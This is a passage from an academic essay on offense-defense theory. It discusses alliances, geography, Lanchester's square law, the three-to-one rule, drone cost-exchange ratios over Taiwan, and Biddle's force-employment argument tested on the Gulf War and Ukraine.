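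The complaint that alliances mix power into the balance is harder to answer. Suppose an attacker has twice its victim's resources and the cost ratio is 1.5. Dividing 2 by 1.5 gives 1.33, so the attack should succeed. If an ally as strong as the victim promises to fight beside it, the attacker's resources only equal those of the two defenders combined. Dividing 1 by 1.5 gives 0.67, so the attack should fail. The alliance changes the forecast by adding to the defenders' resources, while the cost ratio stays at 1.5.

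An analyst who puts the alliance into the balance instead would conclude that the attacker now needs three times the victim's own resources. Dividing 2 by 3 also gives 0.67, but the balance appears to have doubled even though the weapons and terrain are the same. Adding the ally's army to the defender's resources as well would count it twice and give 0.33.

Allies affect Van Evera's two measures differently. One applies when the aggressor and target have comparable resources, which is no longer the case if the target's allies send armies. The other, the resource advantage an aggressor needs, can include allies, but then the balance changes whenever a treaty does.

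Fearon objects that alliances are also partly a reaction to the balance, and Van Evera accepts this. Suppose a researcher scores weapons at −2 because they favor attack, and alliances at +2 because frightened states have banded together. The total is 0, the same as in a calm period with neutral weapons and no alliances. But the first situation becomes very dangerous if one ally backs out, and the total doesn't show this. Lynn-Jones points out that a state may also refuse to join a defensive alliance because its geography makes it feel safe, and that this makes another state easier to conquer.

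Van Evera responds that the theory concerns how feasible conquest is, and that weapons are only part of that. A ruler planning an invasion has to consider everyone who might fight back. Someone who looked only at rifles and railroads would miss alliances, an important reason for restraint in the 1880s. Governments can also change their alliances, unlike their terrain, and Van Evera recommends defensive alliances as one of the best ways to control offensive advantages.

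This is a good argument for studying alliances, but they don't have to be part of the balance. As the example shows, an analyst can add allied forces to the defender's resources and get the same forecast. The exception is an ally that changes the geography of the war, for instance by threatening the attacker's opposite border and forcing it to man two fronts. That can change how much force an attack requires by more than the ally's troop numbers would suggest.

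Lynn-Jones proposes keeping Van Evera's list, adding relative power and cumulativity, and calling it a list of one state's incentives to expand instead of the offense-defense balance. Researchers could rate each incentive as high, medium or low and follow a single country's policy over time. Because the list would explicitly include power, critics could no longer object that it did so implicitly. But it would then be a theory of grand strategy and would no longer measure how hard it is to attack with equal resources.

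### Technology in its geographical setting

Blagden argues that it is meaningless to ask whether a technology favors attack without saying where it will be used. Tanks became suitable for desert warfare only when their engines had adequate sand filters. Truck-mounted nuclear missiles are easier to hide in Russia than in small, crowded Britain. But British missile submarines can easily reach the deep North Atlantic, while China's must start from shallow, busy seas.

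Blagden uses this argument against Mearsheimer, who rejects offense-defense theory but relies on the "stopping power of water". Mearsheimer uses this idea to explain why Britain and the United States, each the strongest state of its time, never tried to conquer the great powers of continental Europe and Asia. Blagden considers this an offense-defense effect, because an ocean stops an army only when someone can contest the crossing. Aircraft carriers make oceans less of a barrier, and antiship missiles restore some of the protection.

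Blagden's evidence comes from attacks that leaders postponed. Germany couldn't follow the British army across the Channel from Dunkirk in 1940, which fits his argument, although much of the reason was Germany's weak navy. The Allied return to France is a better case. The Allies agreed on an invasion in 1942, considered one for 1943, and landed in June 1944, because they judged that a sea crossing needed an even more overwhelming force. Blagden also attributes the delay of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, from mid-May to late June 1941, largely to spring rains that left the ground too wet for tanks, and the two sides' resources hardly changed in those weeks. However, historians also blame Germany's campaign in the Balkans for the delay. A balance that changes with the weather is also of little use for comparing one decade with another.

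Combining technology with geography makes the balance usable again for judging a particular attack at a particular time. Blagden accepts that the balance can then no longer serve as a general cause of war across the international system. He leaves out diplomacy and domestic politics because he treats them as sources of the motives for war, and leaving them out avoids most of the problems with Van Evera's list.

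Blagden defines technology to include the knowledge and skill of the people who use it because, he argues, equipment does nothing by itself. This makes his balance much harder to measure. If one army trains its tank crews better than its rival, its attacks become easier and, by his definition, the balance shifts. Fearon would call that a change in power, as with German tanks in the 1930s. An analyst who wants a number can still combine technology with geography, as Blagden does, but assume that both armies are competent.

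## Estimating the balance from forces and costs

An analyst has to work out how a particular war would go to turn weapons, terrain and the other inputs into a cost ratio. The analyst fixes the defender's force and the attacker's aim, then models an attack by a force of some plausible size, enlarging it until the attack succeeds as often as the chosen threshold requires. The balance is the cost of that attacking force divided by the cost of the defender's.

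Each run is a net assessment of one possible attack. A defense ministry can often stop after one run, because it only has to consider the army its enemy actually has. Measuring the balance takes more runs, because the analyst wants to know how big the enemy's army would have to be for the attack to succeed.

### What one failed offensive implies

Even a single run puts a bound on the balance. Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, assessed whether NATO could stop a Warsaw Pact offensive in central Europe, and found that a Pact advantage of about 1.2 to 1 would not be enough. If an attacker with 1.2 times the defender's strength fails, the balance for that attack must be above 1.2, but it could be 1.3 or 4. Posen wanted to know whether NATO should buy more forces, so he had no reason to keep enlarging the Pact's army until it won.

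As Biddle explains, Posen's model accounts for the front getting longer as an attack advances. Suppose the Pact breaks through on a sector 30 kilometers wide and drives 40 kilometers into West Germany. The bulge has two 40-kilometer flanks, so each army has another 80 kilometers to man. If a division can hold 20 kilometers, each army needs four more divisions. The attacker has to take them from its spearhead, and the defender from its reserves or from quiet sectors, where the line may become thin enough for another breakthrough.

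The 1.2 also depends on how the analyst counts strength. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, thought NATO underrated its own forces by ignoring how much it spent on command and logistics. He judged the two sides' ground forces roughly equal after giving NATO credit for this spending and making reasonable assumptions about mobilization. Suppose the Pact has 90 units of combat strength and NATO has 50, a ratio of 1.8. If better supply and command make each NATO unit count as 1.5 units, the ratio falls to 1.2. A ratio of costs is more useful here than a count of tanks because it includes the price of headquarters and supply trucks.

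### Lanchester's square law

The analyst also needs a rule for how armies wear each other down. The best-known comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it in 1916. Lanchester imagined two forces in full view of each other, with every survivor firing at the enemy. Each side's daily losses then equal the number of enemy units multiplied by the number of units each enemy unit can destroy in a day.

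Let A be the number of attacking units and D the number of defending units. If each attacker destroys a defenders per day and each defender destroys b attackers per day, then

dA/dt = −bD and dD/dt = −aA.

The two sides are evenly matched when they lose the same fraction of their forces each day, which means bD/A = aA/D, or aA² = bD². A side's fighting strength is therefore proportional to its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why the rule is called the square law.

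Suppose 100 units defend prepared positions and each is nine times as effective as an attacking unit. The attacker matches the defender when A² = 9 × 100², where A is the number of attacking units, so it needs 300. If each attacker destroys 0.01 defenders a day, the 300 attackers destroy 3 of the 100 defenders on the first day. Each defender destroys 0.09 attackers a day, so the defenders destroy 9 of the 300. Both sides lose 3 percent, the ratio stays at three to one, and they wear each other down to nothing. With 400 units, the attacker would win with about 265 left.

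A threefold advantage in numbers offsets a ninefold advantage in effectiveness. If the defenders were three times as effective, the attacker would need about 1.7 times as many units.

The ratio of 3 in this example compares numbers of units, so the analyst still has to work out what each side's forces cost. If every unit costs $10 million and the defender has also spent $5 million per unit on bunkers and minefields, the attacker's 300 units cost $3 billion and the defender's 100 units, with their fortifications, cost $1.5 billion, which gives a cost ratio of 2.

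Under the square law, concentrating forces also gives an advantage, which Lanchester illustrated with Trafalgar, using the fleet sizes in Nelson's battle plan. If 40 British ships had fought 46 equally good enemy ships all at once, the British would have lost every ship and the enemy would have had 23 left. But Nelson planned to cut the enemy line in two. If 32 British ships had attacked 23 of the enemy's while the other 8 kept the rest busy, and the survivors on both sides had then fought each other, the British would have won with about 5 ships left. An attacker can often choose where to concentrate, so it may win with fewer forces than the defender has in total.

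Lanchester's law is a poor guide to whole campaigns, though. The basic equations leave out retreat and assume each side spreads its fire perfectly over the surviving enemies. Biddle lists many attempts to check the law against historical battles and judges the results inconclusive. Biddle considers the law useful for thinking about small local fights, but not enough by itself to explain the results of a campaign or the relative advantage of attack and defense.

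### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers have long used a simpler rule, possibly since the American Civil War, that an attacker with three times the defender's numbers can count on success. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, shows that under the square law, treating three to one as the break-even point means assuming the ninefold advantage in the example above.

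In the 1980s, analysts argued at length in *International Security* about the rule and whether NATO could hold central Europe. Mearsheimer used the rule to argue that the Soviets could not win quickly. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, objected to it and proposed a model in which the defender can retreat to reduce its losses, while the attacker decides how hard to press. With the same troops, a defender might lose its army if it holds its ground but keep it if it retreats. The attack's success then depends on how much territory the attacker wanted, which a force ratio doesn't measure.

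Epstein cited battle data collected by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, which Mearsheimer questioned. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the journal ended the exchange after publishing Dupuy's rebuttal in 1989. The institute continues Dupuy's work, so it is hardly neutral, but it has published figures that others can examine.

The Dupuy Institute directs much of its criticism at a 2014 US Army manual, which stated that defenders have historically had a better than even chance of defeating a force about three times their size. *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case … Data Base* (2019), published by the institute, compares that claim with data from fighting between 1904 and 1991, most of it from the Second World War. The table below leaves out 102 engagements in which the attacker made only a limited attack, which slightly raises the attackers'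 success rate.

| Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 62 | 52% |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 133 | 62% |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 108 | 66% |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 49 | 80% |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 48 | 83% |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 40 | 70% |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 29 | 76% |
| 4.06 to 5.87 | 55 | 73% |
| 6.06 to 7.90 | 17 | 88% |
| 8.20 to 17.87 | 17 | 100% |

The manual's claim is wrong for these engagements, which show no distinct change at three to one. The Dupuy Institute also tested the version of the rule in a RAND combat model, in which both sides lose the same fraction of their troops at three to one. Only one of 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and one of 628 twentieth-century engagements came close to that point.

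The table probably understates how many troops an attacker would need in a typical case, because commanders choose when to attack. A commander with fewer troops will usually attack only with some other advantage, such as surprise or better soldiers, so the fact that outnumbered attackers won half the time does not show that attacking is easier than defending. Attackers who brought four times the defender's numbers may have done so because the position was unusually strong.

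Differences in the quality of forces also distort the figures. Around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attackers with at least 1.9 times the defender's numbers won all 21 of their engagements, while Soviet attackers with 1.9 to 2.9 times the defender's numbers failed in four of nine. Offense would therefore look easier in a ratio taken from the German attacks than in one taken from the Soviet attacks, even though the campaigns were the same.

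The American Civil War is a better test because the armies had similar weapons, training and officers. Attackers with 1 to 1.5 times the defender's numbers won 36 percent of 14 battles, and those with slightly more than twice the numbers won three of six. In a set of 30 engagements, mostly from the First World War, attackers with 1 to 1.5 times the numbers won only one of nine. In the larger twentieth-century set, attackers with the same ratio won 55 or 62 percent of the time, depending on whether we count the limited attacks. Levy wanted this sort of comparison between periods. It suggests that attackers needed a larger advantage in the First World War than in the Second, but the evidence is weak because one side of the comparison has only nine engagements.

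These figures are all for battles, but a cost ratio has to cover the whole war. Davis assumes that the three-to-one rule holds in each sector of a front but that the attacker can concentrate on a few sectors and feint elsewhere. In a theater like central Europe, the break-even ratio for total forces is then typically around 1.5. In mobile fighting where the defender has no particular advantage, it may be only 0.8 or 0.9, so a slightly smaller army could win by attacking. The result depends heavily on how fast each side can commit its reserves and whether it can break off a losing fight, regroup and fight again later.

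### Whether war is too uncertain to estimate

The strategist Colin Gray and the military historian Eliot Cohen doubt that anyone can forecast a war well enough to produce such numbers. In Europe in the 1980s, much depended on whether NATO governments would mobilize in time, whether their armies would cooperate, and what Soviet commanders would try. An analyst can assign a number to each of these, but the precision of the final ratio will be misleading.

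Surprise alone can change the estimated balance. The Dupuy Institute estimates that surprise multiplies a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5, and sometimes more. An attacker that would otherwise need three times the defender's numbers would then need between 1.2 and 2 times. Glaser and Kaufmann partly avoid this problem by excluding first moves from their definition of the balance, but the historical evidence still includes surprise attacks, so the analyst has to guess how much the surprise mattered.

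Experts can also disagree completely about the same armies. In *Mearsheimer's Folly*, White (2017) argues that Mearsheimer's confident statements about NATO's capability were clearly wrong. The war never happened, so there is no outcome to settle the disagreement.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that a rough estimate is often enough. If an analyst knows only that the balance is between 2 and 4, and the attacker has 1.3 times the defender's resources, dividing 1.3 by the balance gives between 0.33 and 0.65. The result is below 1 across the whole range, so the attack should fail. The square law also reduces some errors. If the analyst knows only that defending units are between 4 and 16 times as effective as attacking ones, the attacker needs between two and four times the numbers, so a fourfold uncertainty about effectiveness becomes a twofold uncertainty about numbers.

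Relative estimates require even less information. An analyst who wants to know whether a new minefield strengthens the defense can run the same model with and without it. If the model exaggerates the defender's strength in both runs, much of the error may cancel out.

Skeptics use these methods too. Mearsheimer's case that the Soviets could not win quickly was a net assessment. Cohen's main article on the subject, from 1988, calls for better net assessment, which would make little sense if the task were impossible. Anyone who judges that a particular attack would fail with the forces available has set a lower limit on the balance, as Posen did.

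This is a good answer to the claim that the balance can't be measured at all, but it is less reassuring about the case that drew wide interest in the 1980s, a Warsaw Pact attack on NATO. If the Pact had a 1.2-to-1 advantage, its attack would probably have failed at Davis's break-even ratio of 1.5, but it would probably have succeeded if the fighting had become mobile and the ratio had fallen to 0.9. To predict the outcome, an analyst would have had to know which kind of war it would be, and much of Cohen's argument was that nobody knew this.

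### Cost-exchange ratios

Analysts who can't model a whole war sometimes compare the costs of two opposing weapons. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on a particular weapon. If a missile costs $10 million and the defender needs two $8 million interceptors to stop it, the defender spends $1.60 for each dollar the attacker spends. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to the Reagan administration, proposed that the United States deploy missile defenses only if expanding them cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them.

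Cheap nuclear missiles and expensive interceptors preserve the ability to retaliate, which most offense-defense theorists count as defensive. A cost comparison that seems to favor offense can therefore indicate an advantage for defense.

Cheap drones have made the comparison popular again. The PAC-3 MSE, an advanced Patriot interceptor, costs roughly $4 million, while most estimates for an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone are between $20,000 and $50,000. An article in Small Wars Journal notes that defenders routinely fire more than one interceptor at each target. Firing two PAC-3s at a $35,000 drone would cost the defender about $230 for each dollar the attacker spent. The article also says that China could send thousands of cheap drones against Taiwan for the price of one PAC-3. That is plausible for the simplest drones, but $4 million buys only about 114 drones at $35,000 each.

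The ratio can change greatly when the defender buys a different interceptor. The Global Taiwan Institute's *A Cost Too High to Protect the Sky* (2026) reports that the war with Iran has pushed Gulf states to seek Ukraine's low-cost interceptor drones instead of Patriots. If such a drone costs $3,000 and it takes three to bring down a Shahed, the defender spends $9,000, or about 26 cents for every dollar the attacker spends. Using the Patriot figure as the balance between drones and air defense assumes that the defender will keep firing Patriots at drones that cheaper interceptors could bring down.

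Comparing only the prices of the weapons also ignores the value of what they might hit. In March 2026 an Iranian attack on an air base in Saudi Arabia damaged an American E-3 radar aircraft worth $270 million. If a drone had even a 5 percent chance of destroying such an aircraft, the expected loss would be $13.5 million, and firing $8 million of interceptors at the drone would be sensible. The same reasoning can justify losing many drones. CIMSEC, a center for the study of maritime security, observes that $200 drones can be worthwhile even if the enemy destroys dozens of them. Fifty lost drones cost $10,000, which is little if the next one hits something expensive.

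The main problem is that a war involves more than one pair of weapons. Suppose a defender has $10 billion of forces and an attacker needs $30 billion of forces to take its territory, so the balance is 3. The attacker then adds $100 million of drones, and the defender has to spend $2 billion on interceptors to cancel them. The cost-exchange ratio is 20 to 1 against the defender. But the attacker's whole force now costs $30.1 billion and the defender's costs $12 billion, so the balance has fallen only to about 2.5.

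The defender can use drones too. If it spends another $100 million on drones that attack landing craft and supply trucks, and the attacker needs $10 billion more in forces to make up for the losses, the balance becomes 40.1 divided by 12.1, or 3.3. In that case, drones make conquest harder overall, even though the exchange between drones and interceptors still favors the attacker by 20 to 1.

### Drones and the defense of Taiwan

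Taiwan is an obvious place to apply this, because China would have to bring its army across a strait. *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a Center for a New American Security plan described in *War on the Rocks*, would use tens of thousands of cheap uncrewed systems to stop an invasion on the beaches. The *Small Wars Journal* article predicts that equally cheap drones would overwhelm Taiwan's air defenses. Both could be right, because Taiwan's drones could sink and strand an invasion force even if China's drones used up Taiwan's interceptors. A cost ratio for the whole invasion would have to include both uses of drones.

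In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* (2026), Cogan and Panda apply criteria from Glaser and Kaufmann to Taiwan's use of drones against an invasion. They examine cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment, meaning how each side uses its forces. They conclude that drones can help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses, complicating its supply and making it less certain of the outcome beforehand. This advantage depends on Taiwan buying drones at a reasonable price, continuing to produce them under pressure, changing its doctrine and overcoming Chinese countermeasures.

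This shows which way drones could move the balance and under what conditions. To get a number, an analyst would have to choose a Taiwanese force with a known price, decide whether China wants an outlying island or the whole country, and find the cheapest Chinese force that could land and hold that territory. The result would depend heavily on the share of the invasion force that drones destroy on the way. If they destroy 20 percent, China has to send 1.25 times as many troops and vehicles as it needs to land, and if they destroy 60 percent, 2.5 times as many. Jamming that cut losses from 60 to 20 percent would therefore halve the force China has to send.

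Some of Cogan and Panda's conditions also fall outside the balance as Glaser and Kaufmann define it. Under the optimality assumption, the analyst supposes Taiwan has already adopted the best available doctrine, so a failure to adapt would make a real invasion easier without changing the balance. China's manufacturing capacity is mostly a matter of power. The *Small Wars Journal* article cites an estimate that Chinese factories could produce almost a billion armed drones a year if the government ordered them to convert. That would give China far more resources for a war, but it would change the cost ratio only if it changed the price of drones or the number each side needed.

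Cogan and Panda argue that drones shorten the time each side has to adapt, so the balance in the Taiwan Strait keeps changing. Posen could treat the main weapons in central Europe as roughly fixed during a study, but an estimate for Taiwan may be out of date within months if either side finds a better way to jam drones. The analyst would then have to repeat the whole calculation with new loss rates.

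## Whether tactics and skill matter more than technology

An army can improve its chances without changing its weapons much, for example by finding a better way to jam drones or hide from them. Jonathan Shimshoni used this kind of ingenuity to argue against offense-defense theory in a 1990 article about the First World War. He compares good commanders to entrepreneurs because they combine rifles, railroads and trenches, which every army can have, in ways their opponents haven't thought of. If commanders can almost always do this, technology doesn't create a balance that constrains governments.

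Fearon is right to call this a matter of power when a new method improves a state's attack and defense equally. Suppose two states would each need three times the other's spending to conquer it, so the compound balance is 3 times 3, or 9. One state's generals then find a method that makes each dollar they spend twice as effective in both attack and defense. Their state now needs only 1.5 times its rival's spending to conquer it, while the rival needs six times what the first state spends. The compound balance is 1.5 times 6, which is still 9.

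But suppose the new method helps only attackers. The inventive state's ratio falls to 1.5, its rival's stays at 3, and the compound balance drops to 4.5. Once the rival copies the method, the compound balance drops to 2.25. The balance has then moved far toward offense, even though neither state has a new weapon.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that Shimshoni drops the optimality assumption. If the defender could have restored the ratio to 3 by holding back a larger reserve, then the balance was 3 all along.

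This works as a definition, but finding the best response can take years, as it did with tanks after 1940. An analyst can't include the best use of a new weapon in the ratio before anyone has discovered it.

### The modern system

Biddle makes a stronger version of the argument that doesn't depend on unpredictable genius. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) proposed that strategic and tactical choices, more than technology, determine how easy it is to attack or defend. In *Military Power* (2004), he calls the most important set of these choices the "modern system". Armies developed it during the First World War, because by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal for large groups of soldiers to move in the open.

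Attackers who use the modern system advance in small, scattered groups from one piece of cover to the next. Some fire to keep the defenders' heads down, which is called suppression, while others move. Infantry, artillery and tanks protect one another, since a tank can destroy a machine gun but its crew may not notice a soldier with a rocket in a cellar. Junior leaders choose their own routes because generals can't see the terrain in enough detail. Defenders who use the system also hide their positions, spread them over many kilometers from front to rear, and keep a large share of their troops in reserve.

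The depth of the defense can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose attackers who stay under cover advance 2 kilometers a day, and the defender's reserves need four days to arrive. If the defenses are 5 kilometers deep, the attackers get through in two and a half days and can start cutting supply roads. If the defenses are 15 kilometers deep, the attackers have covered only 8 kilometers when the reserves arrive. They could get through in three days by rushing forward at 5 kilometers a day, but they would have to leave cover and would lose many more people. So how many people the attackers lose in a successful attack depends heavily on how the defender has arranged its troops, even if the weapons stay the same.

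Many armies never master these methods. A deep defense means letting the enemy take some territory at first, which is politically painful. Dictators may not want junior officers who act on their own initiative, and conscripts who serve only a few months have little time to learn.

Biddle predicts that deadlier weapons will widen the gap between armies that use the modern system and armies that don't. Better guns and sensors are much more dangerous to soldiers who expose themselves than to soldiers who stay hidden. If both armies are skilled, new technology should therefore have little effect on the results of their battles.

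### Michael and Goodwood

*Military Power* tests Biddle's theory partly on battles that standard theories should get wrong. One is Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918. The Germans broke through with few tanks and only a modest numerical advantage, in a war famous for strong defenses. The Dupuy Institute's *A Comment On The Importance Of Reserves In Combat* (2019) puts the attacking force at 74 divisions and the number of British prisoners at more than 75,000. In Biddle's account, the Germans used modern-system tactics against British defenses that were too shallow.

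Operation Goodwood, the British armored attack near Caen in July 1944, failed even though the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. A theory based on technology or numbers should have predicted success. But the British sent masses of exposed tanks along a narrow front, with too little infantry support, against a deep and well-hidden defense.

Both battles have other possible explanations. Thick fog blinded British gunners on the first morning of Michael, and historians still argue about whether Montgomery really meant Goodwood to break through. Biddle finds these explanations insufficient. His judgment is plausible, because Michael lasted two weeks, much longer than the fog, and the British tanks at Goodwood were badly exposed whatever Montgomery intended.

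The battles are less useful for measuring the offense-defense balance because the losing side in each one had made serious mistakes. The results can show that skill matters, but not what would happen if both sides fought well.

### The statistical tests

Biddle also looked for the effects the theory predicts in three large datasets on wars, battles and military technology. According to *Military Power*, standard measures of national strength predict who wins about as well as a coin toss. This is evidence against theories that measure power by population or military spending, but it isn't direct evidence about tactics.

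The datasets contain no direct record of tactics, so Biddle had to test the theory indirectly. If technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, battle results should become more varied over time, even if the average stays the same. For example, attackers in one decade might lose between 0.5 and 2 soldiers for each defender lost, and attackers several decades later between 0.01 and 4. Biddle's theory predicts this wider spread, whereas theories in which new technology helps all attackers or all defenders predict a change in the average. He also used the nationality of the armies as a rough indicator of how they fought.

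Most of the results fit Biddle's theory better than theories based on numbers or technology. But battles could also have become more varied because rich armies increasingly fought poor ones. Nationality is also a crude indicator, because it reflects wealth and morale as well. The tests make the theory more believable but don't show how much of the variation comes from tactics.

Wars remain hard to forecast even when analysts account for tactics. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports Biddle's own observation that forecasts based on force employment have had a poor record too.

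### Refighting a battle from the Gulf War

The most detailed evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) tried to explain why a coalition of 795,000 troops lost only 240 while defeating Iraq, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Even the best published forecast had been too high by a factor of three.

Superior American tanks can't be the whole explanation, because US Marines with 1960s tanks lost fewer of them than the Army did. Nor had all the Iraqis given up. At the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, an American cavalry regiment came out of a sandstorm and attacked an elite Iraqi brigade that fought back. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. (The Americans probably destroyed another of their own by accident.)

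Biddle blames two Iraqi mistakes in particular. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which marked their positions on the flat desert and couldn't stop a shell. Their forward observers also failed to warn them of the attack, so many crews were outside their vehicles, which they had learned to avoid during weeks of bombing.

Researchers had reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle in a computer simulation, so they could change one factor and rerun it. The table gives American losses out of 68 armored vehicles.

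| Iraqi defense | American attackers | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Good positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions, warning | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Good positions, warning | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions, warning | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
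| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes raises American losses from 2 to almost 50, because each correction removes a different American advantage. Thermal sights let the Americans see Iraqi tanks through the sandstorm from more than 1,600 meters farther away than the Iraqis could see American tanks. If the Iraqi tanks are hidden below ground, the Americans can't see them until they are close, and if the Iraqi crews also have warning, they are ready to fire at that point.

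However, technology has almost as large an effect in these simulations. If the Iraqis make both mistakes but the Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air, American losses rise from 2 to 40. The simulations therefore support Biddle's claim that skill and technology interact, but not the claim that only skill matters. They also don't directly test the prediction about two skilled armies, because none of the eight scenarios pairs a good Iraqi defense with older American equipment.

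Biddle offers some evidence that skill can matter more than technology from the US Army's National Training Center, where American units with modern tanks almost always lose to an opposing force that simulates older Soviet ones. The evidence is impressive, though the opposing force trains there all the time and knows the ground very well.

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that the Gulf War result was overdetermined, meaning that either better technology or better skill alone would have been enough. He cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks at close range did little damage to American ones. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied that the Marines at Burqan weren't attacking prepared defenses, which normally brings much heavier losses. At Wadi al-Batin, at least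 76 Iraqi tanks scored between 4 and 11 hits in total but still destroyed four American tanks, which shows that the American tanks were vulnerable and the Iraqis were poor shots.

Biddle's answer about the two battles is convincing, but he and Press are partly answering different questions. Press asks why the victory was one-sided, while Biddle asks why so few attackers died. How much this difference matters for the cost ratio depends on the losses the attacker will accept. A government willing to lose 10,000 soldiers might have attacked Iraq successfully with older tanks, but one that would accept only a few hundred deaths needed both its own technology and Iraq's mistakes.

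Among other critics, Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed "situation awareness", or how well each side knew what was happening around it. Both factors can fit into an explanation based on interaction, since air power kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles and a warning would have brought them back.

### Drones and the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of Biddle's argument, because two large armies have fought for years with many of the same weapons. In a 2022 article in War on the Rocks, he argued that offensive maneuver was "far from dead" and that both attacks and defenses had succeeded since the war began.

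The depth and preparation of Russian defenses explain the results of three Ukrainian offensives in 2022 and 2023 better than Ukraine's equipment does. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held Russian line in the Kharkiv region and retook thousands of square kilometers within about a week. Near Kherson, stronger Russian forces in prepared positions held out until November, when supply problems forced them to withdraw. Ukraine had more Western tanks when it attacked in the south in the summer of 2023, but it faced deep minefields and trenches and advanced only about ten kilometers in three months.

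Drones became much more important after that. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Drone operators also watch the area behind the front, so an attacker has trouble assembling vehicles without being seen. This makes it harder to concentrate the force that a breakthrough usually requires.

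Russia's advances were extremely slow. A January 2026 study by Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, found that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had averaged 15 to 70 meters a day. The Allied advance on the Somme in 1916 averaged roughly 70 meters a day. Russia captured roughly 5,000 square kilometers in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and Jones and McCabe estimated that it suffered about 415,000 casualties that year, or about 80 per square kilometer.

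The best evidence that drones have strengthened the defense is that so few soldiers can now hold a line. Russia's thin line near Kharkiv collapsed in 2022. In 2025 Ukraine held long stretches of front with two or three soldiers in each position and wide gaps between positions, and Russia still couldn't achieve a comparable breakthrough. Mines and fortifications helped, but Ukraine's success is hard to explain without drones.

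Drones haven't made cover useless, though. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending partly on the operators' skill. If each drone has a 20 percent chance of reaching its target, the chance that at least one of five does is 67 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance, that rises to 92 percent. Better operators therefore need fewer drones to reach a target, and an attacker that is good at jamming and hiding can make the defender use many more.

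Attackers also made some rapid gains after drones became widespread, and surprise, gaps in the line, reserves and communications still affected the results. In August 2024 Ukraine made a surprise attack on weak Russian border defenses and took hundreds of square kilometers of Russia's Kursk region in about a week. In August 2025 small groups of Russian infantry slipped through gaps near Dobropillia and got more than ten kilometers behind the Ukrainian line in a few days, until Ukrainian reserves arrived and cut many of them off. In February 2026, after Russian units lost access to Starlink satellite internet, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometers in five days, according to an analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War.

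Drones can also help attackers directly. In early 2025 Russian drones made the main supply road into Ukraine's foothold in Kursk nearly unusable, and Russian troops retook most of the area in March.

The slow Russian advance is also weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do, because Russia had lost many of its trained soldiers and often sent poorly prepared infantry forward in twos and threes. No better army has attempted such an attack in Ukraine. One might have coordinated jamming, artillery, engineers and its own drones well enough to break through, or it might also have failed because the defender's drones would have found its vehicles before the attack began.

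In *Military Power*, Biddle acknowledges that the modern system would become obsolete if some technology could reliably find and destroy targets on any terrain. Drones have moved warfare in that direction, but they still miss hidden soldiers and often fail to reach the ones they find. They have probably increased the losses in large attacks, but preparation, depth and skill still explain much of why some attacks succeed and others fail.

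### Force employment as part of the balance

Force employment counts as part of the offense-defense balance if both armies share the same methods, and as part of the balance of power if they don't. Suppose two armies both defend with shallow lines, and each would need to spend 1.2 times as much as the other to conquer it. The compound balance, which is the product of the two ratios, is 1.44. If both learn to defend in depth and each ratio rises to 2.5, the compound balance rises to 6.25. Defending has become cheaper relative to attacking for both armies, so the offense-defense balance has changed.

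Under the optimality assumption, an analyst would use 2.5 even while both armies still had shallow lines. If Biddle is right that new technology has made little difference in fighting between skilled armies since 1918, this optimal ratio has also changed little, at least on similar terrain. It would then do little to explain why some decades since 1918 had more wars than others. A ratio based on how armies actually fight would vary much more, but to estimate it, the analyst would need to know a great deal about each army's training and plans.

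Other inputs still matter alongside force employment. A deep defense needs territory to fall back through, enough troops to form a reserve, and transport to move them. A 2005 review of *Military Power* describes Biddle as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology.

Analysts also can't score skill separately and add it to their other measures. In the 73 Easting simulations, thermal sights saved the Americans 14 vehicles when the Iraqis had poor positions and no warning, but 37 when they had poor positions and warning. An analyst therefore has to decide how both armies will fight before estimating how much their weapons will matter.

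## Whether the balance predicts war

Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when attacking is easier. Testing this requires a record of wars and a record of the balance for the same years. Scholars have compiled good lists of wars, but nobody can work out what armies cost in every decade since 1500 and which attacks would have succeeded. Researchers have therefore estimated the balance in other ways, and their results depend heavily on the method they chose.

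### Pooling historians' judgments

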